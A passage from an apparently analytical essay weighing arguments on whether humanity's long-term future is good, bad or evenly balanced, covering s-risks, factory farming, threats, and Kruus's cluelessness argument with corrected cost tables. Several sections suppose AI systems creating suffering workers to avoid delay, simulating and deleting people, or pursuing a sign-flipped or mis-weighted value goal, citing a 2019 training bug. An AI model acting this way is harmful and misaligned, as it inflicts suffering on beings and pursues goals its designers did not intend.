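The difference in likelihood has to be large, because MacAskill also thinks the worst world would be worse than the best world would be good. If the worst world were ten times as bad as eutopia is good, eutopia would have to be more than ten times as likely as the worst world. He judges that the difference in likelihood matters more, and concludes there is some reason to think the expected value of the future is positive.

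Comparing the extremes leaves out the futures in between, which are much more likely than either. MacAskill himself told 80,000 Hours that humanity could very plausibly squander almost all the value it could achieve. In such a future, most welfare would be a by-product of other aims, and the rarity of sadists doesn't show whether that welfare would be positive or negative. The intermediate futures would therefore have to be about neutral on average, or eutopia valuable enough to outweigh them, for the comparison to show that the expected future is good.

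The answer also depends on what welfare is. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation*, MacAskill said that a good future looks fragile to a hedonist, who counts only pleasure and pain, because a civilisation might not care about consciousness or might consist of beings without any. The outlook is much better if welfare means getting what one wants, since future beings will probably have preferences and satisfy them. The hedonist's worry is mainly that the future will be worth nothing. A civilisation without consciousness would contain no suffering either, so this possibility lowers the expected value of the future without making it negative.

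### Evidence from history

The other argument for optimism is based on past progress. Human wellbeing has risen since the Industrial Revolution. The trend for animals is less clear, because there are fewer wild animals than before and many more animals in factory farms, where their lives are worse. MacAskill still guesses that the world is improving. He distinguishes agents, who can plan and change their circumstances, from beings that have experiences but little control over their lives. He expects agents to make up most of the population in the distant future, and if they do, the human trend is the better guide because humans are agents.

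Even for humans, the evidence is stronger for health and wealth than for happiness. In a survey that MacAskill commissioned, about 40% of American respondents said their lives contained more happiness than suffering, and 16% said they contained more suffering. In India, 9% said more suffering. The samples may not represent either country. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (Jacy, 2022) cites the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll that shows little change in happiness since 1972 apart from a dip during the Covid-19 pandemic. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that reported happiness has improved little, if at all, and that mental health problems have become more common. They hope that as people solve more basic problems, people will spend more on mental health.

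Optimists also point to moral progress, such as the abolition of slavery and the spread of democracy and civil rights. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that this progress is weak evidence about the future. People who grew up with modern values will naturally think that values have improved over time. The spread of liberal values may also have been an accident of which countries industrialised first and won the major wars. Or they may have spread because societies in an industrial economy benefit from educating and employing everyone, which would no longer be true if AI did all the work.

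Many of the people who gained rights fought for them through protests, strikes and political movements. Chickens can't do that, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. Designers could make digital minds that never complain, however they are treated. The record of moral progress is therefore weakest as evidence about how people will treat powerless beings, who might make up most of a large future.

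MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that both the historical and the theoretical arguments are "pretty weak as far as evidence goes". The theoretical one has the advantage that it only needs agents to keep preferring good things to bad ones and to have the power to act on that preference, whereas the historical one needs a trend to continue for millions of years. *Axiological Cluelessness* accepts that such a principle could favour good outcomes but warns that principles of human behaviour, like trends, may stop holding at some point. This seems most likely if the agents are no longer human.

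### Factory farming as a test

Factory farming is the best available test of the claim that indifference does little harm. Farmers don't want chickens to suffer, and most people say they care about farm animals' welfare. Yet factory farming, which did not exist in 1900, now kills over 70 billion land animals a year. Brauner and Grosse-Holz list it with war and slavery as a case where the side effects on the victims are worse than the benefits to everyone else. Moorhouse and MacAskill go further in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), writing that the suffering of farmed animals may outweigh most or all of the recent gains in human wellbeing.

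*An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*, an essay on an online forum, describes how Ben, who wrote it, had become convinced that the future would probably be bad because technology had made life worse for farmed chickens. Farmers used to let chickens outside at least some of the time, because the birds needed sunlight to make vitamin D. Synthetic vitamins allowed farmers to keep chickens indoors for life, and antibiotics allowed farmers to pack them closely together. A friend changed Ben's mind about the future over lunch in 2014.

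The friend answered that people are lazy rather than cruel. They chose factory farming because it was the easiest way to get cheap meat, and it happened to be cruel. With better technology, the easiest way will often involve no conscious beings. Cars and trucks replaced horses and mules, meat grown from cells could replace farmed animals, and robots could harvest cocoa in place of slaves. Once the kinder method costs about the same, even a weak preference for kindness is enough for people to choose it. Some people already pay extra for products they believe are more humane, and Ben knows of no large group that pays extra for cruelty.

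This is a good answer for farmed animals if meat made without animals becomes cheap and people accept it, which Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider likely but not certain. It is less reassuring when customers want a conscious being. Readers of Ben's essay pointed out that someone who wanted a realistic historical game might fill it with conscious characters, and that computers could run enormous numbers of them. Suffering might also be useful for learning. People who love nature might spread wild animals to other planets without meaning harm.

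A world with less suffering isn't necessarily a good one. Ben assumed that steady improvement would eventually bring the total above zero, but it could level off below zero. And if the easy solutions work by removing consciousness, they remove happiness along with suffering. Ben replied that the expected value is positive as long as there is some chance that humanlike values survive and produce good lives. That follows only if the other futures are neutral or better on average, and factory farming is a reason to doubt that they are.

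Jacy notes that factory farming can support either side. If the suffering is unintended, it is evidence that people mean well, but also that good intentions matter less than optimists think. One can also call the suffering intended, since people could stop it and choose not to.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also reply that nobody can yet build minds for happiness, so factory farming shows the harm indifference does when benevolent people have no comparably powerful tool. Once such minds are possible, a few altruists could do enough good to outweigh a great deal of careless harm. This could well be true, but it can't be tested yet. It depends on altruists controlling enough resources and wanting to create happy minds, and on such minds being far more efficient than side effects, as in the table above. Anyone who sees no value in creating additional happy beings will not accept it.

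### Threats and trade between future agents

An agent can also cause suffering on purpose without wanting it for its own sake. For example, an agent indifferent to digital minds could threaten to torture millions of them unless an agent who cares about them hands over some resources, and might carry out the threat if refused. Opposed preferences may be very rare, but this kind of harm requires only an unscrupulous agent and another who cares about the victims. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention blackmail as a possible motive, but expect it to use few resources because conflict leaves everyone worse off.

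In Forethought's essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse treat threats as a much bigger problem. If suffering counts for more than happiness, threats that use only a small share of future resources could destroy most of the future's value. On some moral views, such threats would probably make the future bad overall. MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that future societies would agree on a stable legal system to prevent threats, and they say they have not studied the subject in depth.

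They also offer a new reason for optimism, which they call moral trade. Most people might not care about digital minds, but if treating them well takes few resources, a minority who do care could offer the rest something in return for doing it. Very capable AI could make such deals easy to find and enforce. This gives a specific mechanism for Brauner and Grosse-Holz's claim that a little concern can have a large effect. But it works only if the minority has something to trade. If a dictator or a small group holds all the power, there may be nobody who both cares about digital minds and has something to offer.

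These considerations changed MacAskill's estimate of how good the future will be if humanity survives. In 2022 he put its expected value below 1% of the value of the best feasible future. He later raised this to about 10%, and by August 2025 he had settled on 5% to 10%. All these figures are positive, but he now thinks that improving the futures in which humanity survives is about as important as ensuring that it does. In *Better Futures*, he still relies on a form of the original asymmetry, since he expects agents to create bad things less often than they miss opportunities to create good ones.

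### How strong a conclusion its holders draw

Brauner and Grosse-Holz say that the expected value of settling space seems positive on a majority, "but not overwhelming majority", of welfarist views. They think it would be negative only on views that give relatively strong priority to preventing suffering or other bad things. They later make the stronger claim that efforts against extinction are robustly positive on many views. For that claim, they also consider what might replace humanity, the chance that later generations could correct mistakes, and the other benefits of such efforts.

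Someone could accept that most welfarist views favour survival and still doubt that survival is good, if they put much of their confidence in a view that does not favour it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also say that their argument has less force for people whose values, even after reflection, would differ greatly from those of most other people. The argument leaves open how much future preferences will overlap with ours, how digital minds feel when nobody cares about them, and how large deliberate effects will be compared with side effects.

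A commenter, zdgroff, was similarly cautious in a *Discussion Thread* (2025) on whether to prioritise preventing extinction or improving the future, writing that the value of the future seems positive "but not robustly so". The commenter's main reason is theoretical, and they consider the historical record ambiguous.

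## The view that the expected future is bad or not clearly good

Many critics of this optimism work on reducing suffering. They argue that a technologically mature civilisation could cause enormous suffering while pursuing ordinary goals, and that good intentions would do little to prevent it. Few of them expect such a civilisation to be sadistic. Some conclude that the expected future is bad, and others only that nobody should assume it is good.

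Their central concept is the s-risk, short for suffering risk. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines it as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. Such suffering doesn't necessarily make the future bad overall. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) gives the example of a future with 10^25 unhappy beings and 10^35 happy ones. The unhappy beings would outnumber today's human population by more than a thousand trillion to one. But there would be ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one, so someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally would still call this future excellent.

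Sotala and Gloor therefore use a separate term, "pan-generational net suffering", for a future in which mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones over all of time. If the lives are about equally intense, such a future is net negative even at a suffering weight of 1. Showing that this will happen is much harder than showing that some future beings will suffer terribly.

Weighting happiness and suffering equally, the Center on Long-Term Risk expects the future to contain more happiness than suffering, and plausibly quite a bit more. But most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures that contain vast amounts of it, so the median future is less likely to be good. For the future to be good in expectation, the ratio of expected happiness to expected suffering has to be greater than the weight given to suffering relative to happiness. Some well-known effective altruists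 (people who try to do the most good they can with their time and money) had privately put the ratio at a million to one, which would make the future good in expectation at almost any finite weight. Althaus and Gloor think this ratio is far too high for such an uncertain subject.

### Beings used as tools

Suffering can be a side effect of useful work. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* compares this to slavery. Except when punishing people, slaveholders mostly did not set out to cause suffering, but tolerated it because they cared little about the people they enslaved.

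A civilisation spread across many stars would need an enormous amount of labour and computation to run factories, build machines and plan. Whoever was in charge, human or AI, would have reason to use the cheapest workers that could do the job. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, so artificial workers that feel pain might be the cheapest kind that reliably avoid damage and mistakes. If nobody in charge cared about them, their number would grow with the economy. Brian Tomasik and others use the term "suffering subroutines" for such programs when they run inside larger systems.

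These workers might not have much happiness to make up for it. Sotala and Gloor draw on psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions prompt specific reactions, such as fleeing from danger, while positive emotions encourage open-ended play that builds skills and friendships. An AI that supplied its workers with everything they needed might find their fear useful but gain little from their friendships. This guess applies a theory about humans to artificial minds, and Sotala and Gloor present it only as a possibility.

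Competition could have a similar effect even if people cared. Bostrom has pointed out that anxious or unhappy minds might be the most productive. The economist Robin Hanson is more hopeful about an economy run by brain emulations (computer copies of human brains), which he expects to work most of the time and generally be happy. Sotala and Gloor reply that this depends on a lucky match between what is profitable and what feels good.

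Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that a little concern would prevent most of this suffering. DiGiovanni agrees that the problem probably won't arise if painless workers are easy to design, but thinks it is unclear whether they are. If they are hard to design, some of those in charge may not care enough to make the effort.

An AI might also use suffering workers to avoid delay. Sotala and Gloor imagine an AI that gives happiness and suffering equal weight and accepts Bostrom's estimate that every second of delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives. Spending a year developing painless workers would then lose about 3 × 10^21 potential lives, so the AI might send out suffering ones instead. This choice improves the future by the AI's own standard, so vast suffering could occur without making the total negative when happiness and suffering count equally.

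### Simulations

A sufficiently detailed simulation of a mind might have experiences. DiGiovanni argues that many civilisations would want detailed simulations because they give better forecasts, and that this detail also makes the simulated beings more likely to be capable of suffering. To learn what aliens it might meet, a civilisation could simulate the evolution of life on many kinds of planets. Each run might contain countless generations of animals that starve, fall ill or are eaten, and the researchers might let this happen because intervening would spoil the results.

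An AI could also study human psychology by simulating people, putting them in various situations and deleting them afterwards. Bostrom calls this "mind crime". Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, adds that AIs at war might plan by simulating many possible battles in detail.

The amount of suffering would depend on how much detail the simulators need. Computing uses money or energy, so they would have a reason to leave out anything that didn't improve the forecast, possibly including the inner lives of the simulated beings. The beings could also have good experiences. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges in a note that processes nobody designed for welfare could produce happiness as well as suffering. It still expects the risks of such processes to outweigh the benefits for people who give suffering at least somewhat more weight than happiness.

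### Conflict, threats and cruelty

Powerful agents may also cause suffering deliberately, for instance by carrying out a threat to harm minds that a rival cares about. It may seem that intelligent agents would always reach a deal instead, since both sides would be better off.

Rational actors sometimes fail to reach such deals. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 that states may go to war because each has private information about its strength and a reason to bluff, or because neither can trust the other to keep an agreement. DiGiovanni argues that similar explanations apply to advanced AIs. Greater intelligence might help them verify each other's claims and make binding promises, but it doesn't guarantee that they can. Jacy notes two reasons for hope. Agents could commit in advance to ignoring threats, and a threat can work without anyone carrying it out.

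Some agents value others' suffering for its own sake. DiGiovanni accepts that this is unusual, and the optimists' argument relies heavily on how rare it is. But sadism tends to occur with narcissism, psychopathy and a talent for manipulation, so sadists may be more likely than other people to seek and gain power. The desire for retribution is much more common than sadism. Many people believe that serious wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than is needed to deter or reform them, and a dictator with advanced technology could keep prisoners alive to punish them indefinitely.

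Sotala and Gloor describe a future in which the makers of the first superintelligent AI instruct it to give every living human a planet or galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. They consider it practically certain that some owners would use theirs for cruelty. If one in 10,000 of eight billion owners did so, there would be 800,000 such places. That would be a catastrophe for the victims, but the value of the whole future would depend mainly on the other 99.99% of territories.

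Rarity is therefore a better argument against a negative total than against s-risks. Sotala and Gloor discuss Carl Shulman's version of this argument, in which even a weak preference for pleasure could make the total positive if minds built for pleasure need no more energy than minds built for suffering. They say this suggests that net suffering could be unlikely unless a single uncompassionate power prevents anyone from building minds for pleasure.

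### AI systems that almost share human values

An AI with almost human values might fill the universe with conscious beings, and a mistake about what is good for them could affect all of them. Tomasik calls this a "near miss" on his website Reducing Suffering. An AI that wants only paperclips might create suffering when doing so is useful, but otherwise has no interest in conscious beings.

In the extreme case, the AI contains a perfect description of what humans value, but a sign error makes it produce as little of that as possible. In the milder case, people ask for as many happy beings as possible, but the AI slightly misunderstands happiness and creates minds with severe depression or anxiety. Each mind would suffer much less in the milder case because the AI isn't trying to cause suffering.

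An error like the reversed sign has already happened on a small scale. DiGiovanni cites a 2019 case at OpenAI in which developers tried to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug made the model produce as much of that text as possible. Tomasik notes that routine checks and independent teams could catch such errors, and he hopes the sign example is unrealistic.

An AI could also learn human values accurately and still give some of them the wrong weight. Sotala and Gloor mention the Victorian opponents of anaesthesia in childbirth, who thought the "improper" dreams it might cause were worse than the pain. An AI that learned from history might pick up priorities like these and make them permanent. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* raises the same worry about AI that faithfully follows today's values, because people give little priority to preventing suffering.

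Tomasik roughly estimates how much damage near misses could do. Suppose the future would otherwise contain one millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. Teaching an AI to prevent suffering could then remove at most that millionth. But if an error reversed the sign of that goal, the AI would create as much suffering as it could, a million times more. Teaching the AI this goal would therefore do more harm than good if the chance of such an error were greater than one in a million.

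By the same reasoning, the danger of a near miss is close to zero if nobody tries to give AI human values, rises as attempts partly succeed, and falls to zero again if they succeed completely. Nobody knows what degree of partial success is most dangerous. Tomasik is also unsure whether near misses are worse overall than AIs with unrelated goals, because an AI that had learned something of human values might avoid causing the very worst forms of agony, while an AI built to make paperclips would have no reason to avoid them.

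### How likely such outcomes are

These scenarios are vivid, and people may give them more weight than the evidence supports. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* similarly criticizes the writer Phil Torres, who warned that settling space could have terrible consequences. It accepts that s-risks belong in any discussion of humanity's future in space, but calls Torres's picture of conflict there "largely flawed" and warns that taking such arguments too seriously could delay or prevent future flourishing.

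The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that each scenario may be improbable while the chance that at least one occurs is fairly high. If there were twenty independent routes to astronomical suffering, each with a 2% probability, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 33%. People tend to underestimate such combined probabilities. The Center also cites the lives of wild animals as weak evidence that a process indifferent to welfare can cause enormous suffering.

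However, the routes above are not independent, because most of them require computers that can suffer. If there is a 10% chance that such computers are possible, the routes that depend on them cannot have a combined probability above 10%, however many there are. There are also many possible routes to vast happiness, and the same calculation applies to them.

Bias could distort the estimates in either direction. Althaus and Gloor, like Vinding, suspect wishful thinking. Jacy thinks excessive optimism is the bigger danger among effective altruists, and guesses that over 90% of those Jacy has asked had never considered the value of humanity's expansion into space. But Jacy adds that the bias can go the other way in groups where pessimism is fashionable.

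Writers who take s-risks seriously disagree about how likely they are. Sotala and Gloor argue that s-risks are about as probable as extinction. DiGiovanni thinks the worst ones are much less likely than extinction, and mentions two general reasons to expect s-risks to be very improbable: direct evidence for them is lacking, and most agents have goals other than causing suffering. DiGiovanni still thinks s-risks deserve attention, because technology gives powerful agents the means to cause much more suffering if they ever have a reason to.

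In an essay last updated in 2019, Tomasik estimates a probability of about 70% that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevents. The main reason is that life on a planet's surface captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and settlers who captured more could run vastly more minds. Unless suffering were extremely rare among those minds, total suffering would increase, even if the settlers also rescued wild animals on other planets.

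This is Tomasik's personal judgement, not the result of a model or survey. It also counts only suffering. A future with ten times as many people, each suffering half as much as people do now, would contain five times as much suffering, and so would count as worse no matter how happy those people were. Someone could therefore accept the 70% and still believe that the future will probably be good. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, considers astronomical suffering, extinction and a failure to create positive value in relation to one another, partly because measures against one may increase the risk of another.

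### Replies to the argument from preferences

The scenarios show how vast suffering might come about, but not that it would outweigh happiness. To challenge the optimists' estimate of the total, pessimists must also answer the argument that powerful agents will mostly want good things and get them. DiGiovanni has replied to Brauner and Grosse-Holz in detail.

Part of the reply is historical. Someone in 1921 who predicted that moral progress would prevent any large increase in the suffering people cause would have been badly wrong because of factory farming, even though moral concern did widen over the following century. DiGiovanni thinks the same could happen with artificial minds, which are even stranger to us than animals are, though it may be too early to tell how people will treat them. A 1921 prediction of longer and healthier human lives would have been right, so the example mainly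 undermines confidence that the future will go well for beings who have no power.

DiGiovanni also doubts that wiser agents would necessarily create a good future. A species whose members all thought that life's pleasures could not justify its suffering would be unlikely to survive, as would a culture that discouraged having children. Any civilisation that lasts will therefore tend to believe that spreading life is good, whether or not it is. Future agents might share the considered values of most people today and still create a bad world, because those values could have the same bias. The argument weakens the evidence from people's approval of life, but it doesn't show that they are mistaken, since they would also approve of life if it were worth spreading.

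For this reason DiGiovanni rejects the guess by Brauner and Grosse-Holz that future agents will devote 40 times as many resources to altruistic aims as to opposed ones. Some agents who mean to help will increase extreme suffering by creating more life, so DiGiovanni would put the ratio at 10 to 1 at most. In the earlier calculation, where altruists control 4% of resources, this raises the opposed share from 0.1% to 0.4%. If purpose-built minds are 1,000 times as efficient as side effects, the future is still good at a suffering weight of 1 or 4, but at a weight of 10 its net value falls from 0.020 to about −0.010. Both ratios are guesses, so the calculation shows how sensitive the result is to them, but not which side is right.

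### Why good futures may need more to go right

Many people who think about the long-term future believe that value is complex. They think a very good world needs several things together, perhaps happiness, freedom, knowledge, friendship and variety, and that a world lacking one of them may be worth little. But severe pain seems bad on its own. The philosopher Thomas Hurka compares a world of intense but mindless pleasure, which may be somewhat good, with a world of intense physical pain, which is terrible.

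DiGiovanni points out that this is a problem for the optimists, who expect agents with advanced technology to produce what we value in huge quantities. Complex goods are harder to produce than simple ones and may need orders of magnitude more resources. Most futures that fall short of the ideal could then contain plenty of simple suffering and little complex value, and the expected total value would depend on whether the few ideal futures were good enough to compensate.

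A small example shows how much the number of conditions can matter. Suppose a future is worth 100 if ten conditions all hold and −10 if any of them fails, and that each condition independently has an 80% chance of holding. All ten hold with a probability of about 11%, so the expected value is

0.107 × 100 − 0.893 × 10 = 1.8.

If there are twelve conditions, the probability falls to about 7% and the expected value to −2.4.

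The conditions are probably not independent. A civilisation that had secured freedom and knowledge might be much more likely to secure the rest, which would raise the probability of the ideal future. The example also assumes that every failure leaves a bad world, but many might leave one that is mildly good or empty. Sotala and Gloor compare the situation to the opening of *Anna Karenina*, where happy families are all alike and each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. The comparison explains why the best outcome may be rare, but a future that falls short of it could still be good.

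The argument is also weaker for someone who thinks that simple pleasure is valuable and can cancel out simple pain. DiGiovanni concedes that averting extinction is probably good in expectation for utilitarians who recognise only one kind of value and don't give suffering much more weight than happiness. The disagreement with Brauner and Grosse-Holz over whether averting extinction is good in expectation is therefore largely a moral one, about how much suffering happiness can outweigh and whether value is complex. Evidence about future behaviour also matters.

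### Jacy's survey of the arguments

Jacy thinks most writers on both sides have relied on a few favourite arguments, and tries to list every argument about how good the future would be if humanity survives and settles space. The list has six arguments for a good future, six for a bad one and eleven that could favour either. The first twelve form rough pairs.

| Subject | For a good future | For a bad future |
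|---|---|---|
| History | Violence, disease and poverty have declined | People have harmed each other and animals on a huge scale |
| Intentions | People mostly want good things, and technology helps them get them | People also want power, status and revenge |
| Evolution | It can favour altruists, especially those who care about the future | It tends to produce more suffering than happiness |
| Power | Beings with welfare may be able to protect themselves | Many may be unable to |
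| Dealings between agents | Cooperation benefits those who take part | Threats to cause suffering can also pay |
| Other | If moral facts exist, future beings may discover and follow them | People with great wealth can still be very unhappy |

The other eleven include arguments about where the zero point of welfare lies, what digital minds would be like, and what would exist without humanity. Jacy adds supporting points and objections to most of the arguments. For example, the decline in poverty is weak evidence about beings unlike today's humans, and wealthy people's unhappiness doesn't show that their lives are worse than nothing.

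Jacy then scored each argument by how strongly it favoured a good or bad future, and combined the scores in different ways. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. These percentages describe how often different methods gave each result, not the probability of a good or bad future. The scores are subjective, and some of the arguments overlap, so it's easy to count the same evidence twice. Jacy warns readers not to trust the numbers much and encourages them to make their own.

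After also taking other people's opinions into account, Jacy concludes that the expected value of humanity's expansion is "not highly positive". Unlike most of the pessimistic arguments above, this one gives a unit of suffering the same weight as a unit of happiness, but accepting it requires trusting a long series of intuitive judgements. Jacy expects to learn more from research on digital minds and on cooperation between AI systems than from further argument of this kind, which had done little to change Jacy's mind in the previous eight years.

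## The view that good and bad futures are about equally likely

Someone who finds the arguments for a good future and a bad future equally unconvincing may conclude that the two are equally likely. Nicholas Kruus defends a version of this view in *Axiological Cluelessness* (axiology is the study of what is good or bad). The strong form of his position is that nobody knows anything about how good or bad the world will be thousands of years from now, so everyone should treat good and bad futures as equally probable. The weak form is that people know something about it, but so little that any estimate of the future's value has to allow for their ignorance.

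### From poor forecasts to equal odds

Kruus argues from the record of forecasting, including more than the studies of political experts mentioned earlier. A review of long-term quantitative forecasts found that forecasting even 30 years ahead is extremely difficult because trends break. Some demographers think population forecasts should stop at about 30 years. Climate scientists make projections for 2100, but the UN's climate panel has low confidence in many of them. "Superforecasters", who have an unusually good record, make errors about twice as large a year before an event as just before it. Kruus expects their accuracy to fall to the level of chance at some point less than a century ahead.

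The philosopher Karl Popper reached a similar conclusion through theory. He argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends heavily on what people will discover, and knowing a future discovery now would mean it had already been made.

If we cannot forecast the distant future, nothing seems to favour a good one over a bad one. Kruus therefore applies the principle of indifference, which gives each a probability of 50%. Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* (2016) that the principle works well for a coin when all you know is that someone is about to flip it. Kruus also assumes that every good future has an equally likely counterpart that is just as bad, so the expected value of the long-term future is zero.

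Kruus considers whether AI could forecast the distant future reliably, but argues that this makes no difference until the forecasts exist. Anyone who finds the result absurd can deny that we are completely ignorant, or stop using the principle to assign probabilities under ignorance.

### The price of a life-year at even odds

Kruus recalculated Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates of the cost per life-year saved through biosecurity. If the future has an expected value of zero, the life-years at stake fall from 10^16 to the 4×10^11 of people now alive. Kruus compared the new costs with $100 per life-year, roughly what top global health charities need to save a year of life, according to the charity evaluator GiveWell. Five of the six original estimates were below $100, but at even odds only one of Kruus's published figures is.

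Those published figures contain errors. The number of life-years has fallen by a factor of 25,000, so each should cost 25,000 times as much, but most of the published costs are only about 250 times higher. Those costs match a programme that removes 99% of the risk, whereas Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one that removes 1%. Kruus also copied one of the six risk estimates as 0.005 instead of 0.0005. The table shows the published costs next to corrected ones.

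| Expected extinction events per century | Original cost per life-year | Even odds, published | Even odds, corrected | 50.1% good, published | 50.1% good, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | $0.125 | $32 | $3,125 | $0.40 | $61 |
| 0.0005 | $5 | $126 | $125,000 | $1.60 | $2,450 |
| 0.00014 | $18 | $4,509 | $446,000 | $57 | $8,750 |
| 0.00008 | $31 | $7,891 | $781,000 | $99.83 | $15,300 |
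| 0.00005 | $50 | $12,626 | $1.25 million | $160 | $24,500 |
| 0.0000016 | $1,600 | $394,571 | $39 million | $4,991 | $766,000 |

With the correction, all six estimates miss the benchmark at even odds, the best by a factor of 31. This strengthens Kruus's point about even odds. The corrected costs are similar in scale to the $770 to $9.7 million that Millett and Snyder-Beattie got when they discounted the future at 1% a year.

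Kruus's other finding does not hold on the corrected figures. On the published figures, 50.1% confidence in a good future brings four of the six estimates back below $100, but on the corrected figures it brings back only one. Getting four below $100 takes about 66% confidence if the future is either wholly good or wholly bad. Kruus used a more gradual model, with 100 possible futures ranging from one where every life is good to one where every life is bad. In that model it takes about 81%, because the average good future is only half as good as the best one.

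These estimates are for biological risks, most of which are tiny. The action in the running example cuts the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, far more than $250 billion buys in any row of the table. At even odds of a good or bad future, it saves 4×10^8 life-years, so it would match the health charities if it cost $40 billion. If the chance of a good future were 50.1%, it would match them at a cost of about $2 trillion. At even odds, whether work on AI risk beats the best charities therefore depends on how cheaply it can reduce the risk.

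### Why a slight lean matters so much

Suppose again that the future holds 10^16 life-years, all good with probability p and otherwise all equally bad. Its expected value is

p × 10^16 − (1 − p) × 10^16 = (2p − 1) × 10^16.

Adding the people now alive and multiplying by the 0.1-point cut in risk gives the value of the action.

| Probability of a good future | Expected value of the future, in good life-years | Value of the action |
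|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2×10^14 | about 2×10^11 |
| 50.1% | 2×10^13 | about 2×10^10 |
| 50.002% | 4×10^11 | 8×10^8 |
| 50% | 0 | 4×10^8 |
| 49.998% | −4×10^11 | 0 |
| 49.9% | −2×10^13 | about −2×10^10 |
| 49% | −2×10^14 | about −2×10^11 |

If p is 50.1%, as in the earlier example, the future is worth fifty times what people now alive stand to lose. At 49.9%, the action does almost as much harm as it did good at 50.1%. Present people's lives outweigh the future only if p is between 49.998% and 50.002%. Someone who says the odds are "about even" hasn't said whether preventing extinction is good, because almost every probability near 50% makes it either very good or very bad.

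The range is wider if the future is smaller. For a future of S life-years, the action becomes harmful when p falls below

1/2 − (2×10^11)/S.

Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, offers a simple way to think about S. Sittler writes the value of the future as a sum over periods of time,

V = Σ P(t) × N(t) × Q(t),

where P(t) is the probability that humanity survives to period t, N(t) is the expected number of beings who matter morally at that time, and Q(t) is the average value of their lives. If the risk of extinction is 1% in every century, humanity can expect to last another 99 centuries. With 10 billion people that comes to about 10^14 life-years, and the action is harmful below 49.8%. If the risk is 50% per century, humanity can expect to last one more century, and the action is harmful only below 30%.

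Sittler's formula also separates the near future from the distant one. Suppose the century after the present generation has 10 billion people whose lives are half as good as a good life. Even if Q(t) is zero in every later century, they add 5×10^11 good life-years, which is more than people now alive stand to lose. Kruus leaves these people out, reasoning that the next thousand years or so are unlikely to hold an astronomical number of people. That is reasonable in a comparison with 10^16 life-years, but it understates the value of preventing extinction if good and bad futures are equally likely.

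Kruus also calculated how probable a good future must be for the future's expected value to reach 10^14 lives, the smallest figure that Greaves and MacAskill use. The required probability is 50.00000001% with 10^24 future people, 50.01% with 10^18, and 100% with 10^14. If only 30 billion more people will ever live, as in one projection of a shrinking population, no probability is high enough.

The 100% figure comes from Kruus's threshold of 10^14 good lives, which a future of 10^14 people can reach only if it is certain to be good. Kruus admits that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and futures that miss it can still matter a great deal. At a probability of 60%, a future of 10^14 people is worth 2×10^13 good lives, or 2,500 for every person now alive. Even the future with 30 billion people is worth 6 billion good lives at that probability.

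### Whether good and bad futures come in matching pairs

A well-known problem with the principle of indifference is that the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. In Greaves's example of a book drawn from a shelf, the chance that the book is red is a half if the possibilities are red and not red, but a tenth if one lists ten colours. Similarly, dividing futures into good and bad gives each 50%, but someone could just as well list a good future, one that is bad through neglect and one that is bad through cruelty, and give each a third. In the running example, the expected value of the future then drops from zero to about −3×10^15.

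Kruus replies to this problem that the principle is still safe when every possibility has an exact counterpart, and writes that for every utopia there is an equally plausible dystopia. The idea of exact counterparts comes from Greaves. In Greaves's example, helping an old lady across the road might somehow lead to a murderous dictator in the next century, but so might not helping her, and nobody has any reason to believe one story more than the other. Greaves is pairing the same outcome with two different actions, whereas Kruus pairs two opposite outcomes, which need not be equally easy to bring about.

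A world where people spend their lives seeking food, company and comfort because they enjoy them is much easier to believe in than its counterpart, where people work just as hard at making themselves miserable. Optimists rely on this difference, while pessimists rely on others, for example that a good world may need many things to go right, so a single failure could be enough to make it bad. These differences point in opposite directions, but all of them are reasons to doubt that a good world and its bad counterpart are equally likely. It would be a remarkable coincidence if they cancelled out to within a few thousandths of a percentage point.

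Greaves does not think the principle covers such cases, because no plausible rule requires a probability of exactly 50% when there are real arguments on both sides and nobody knows how to weigh them. One of Greaves's examples is whether saving children from malaria makes the world better in the long run, given its effects on population. *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?* (2025), a forum essay, applies the point to existential risk. It lists more than a dozen considerations, such as whether people will stop farming animals or take wildlife to other planets, and argues that having too many reasons to weigh is different from having none. In *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), Yim rejects Greaves's distinction between easy and hard cases, but concludes that ignorance is a bigger problem than Greaves thinks, which does not support even odds.

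Some of Kruus's arguments fit the hard case better. To answer the objection that human lives are almost always worth living, Kruus cites research suggesting that wild animals experience more suffering than enjoyment and that evolution can favour unpleasant emotions. Those findings answer the objection only if they are evidence about the distant future, and in that case we are not completely ignorant of it.

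Even if good and bad futures were equally likely, the expected value would also not be zero if they differed in size. Sittler treats size and quality as independent but expects larger futures to be somewhat better, because the technology that supports a huge population would also help those who control it to live well. Suppose two futures are equally likely, one with 10^16 life-years at an average of 0.1 and one with 10^12 at −0.1. The expected value is about 5×10^14. If larger futures instead contain more neglected animals or digital minds, the expected value is negative.

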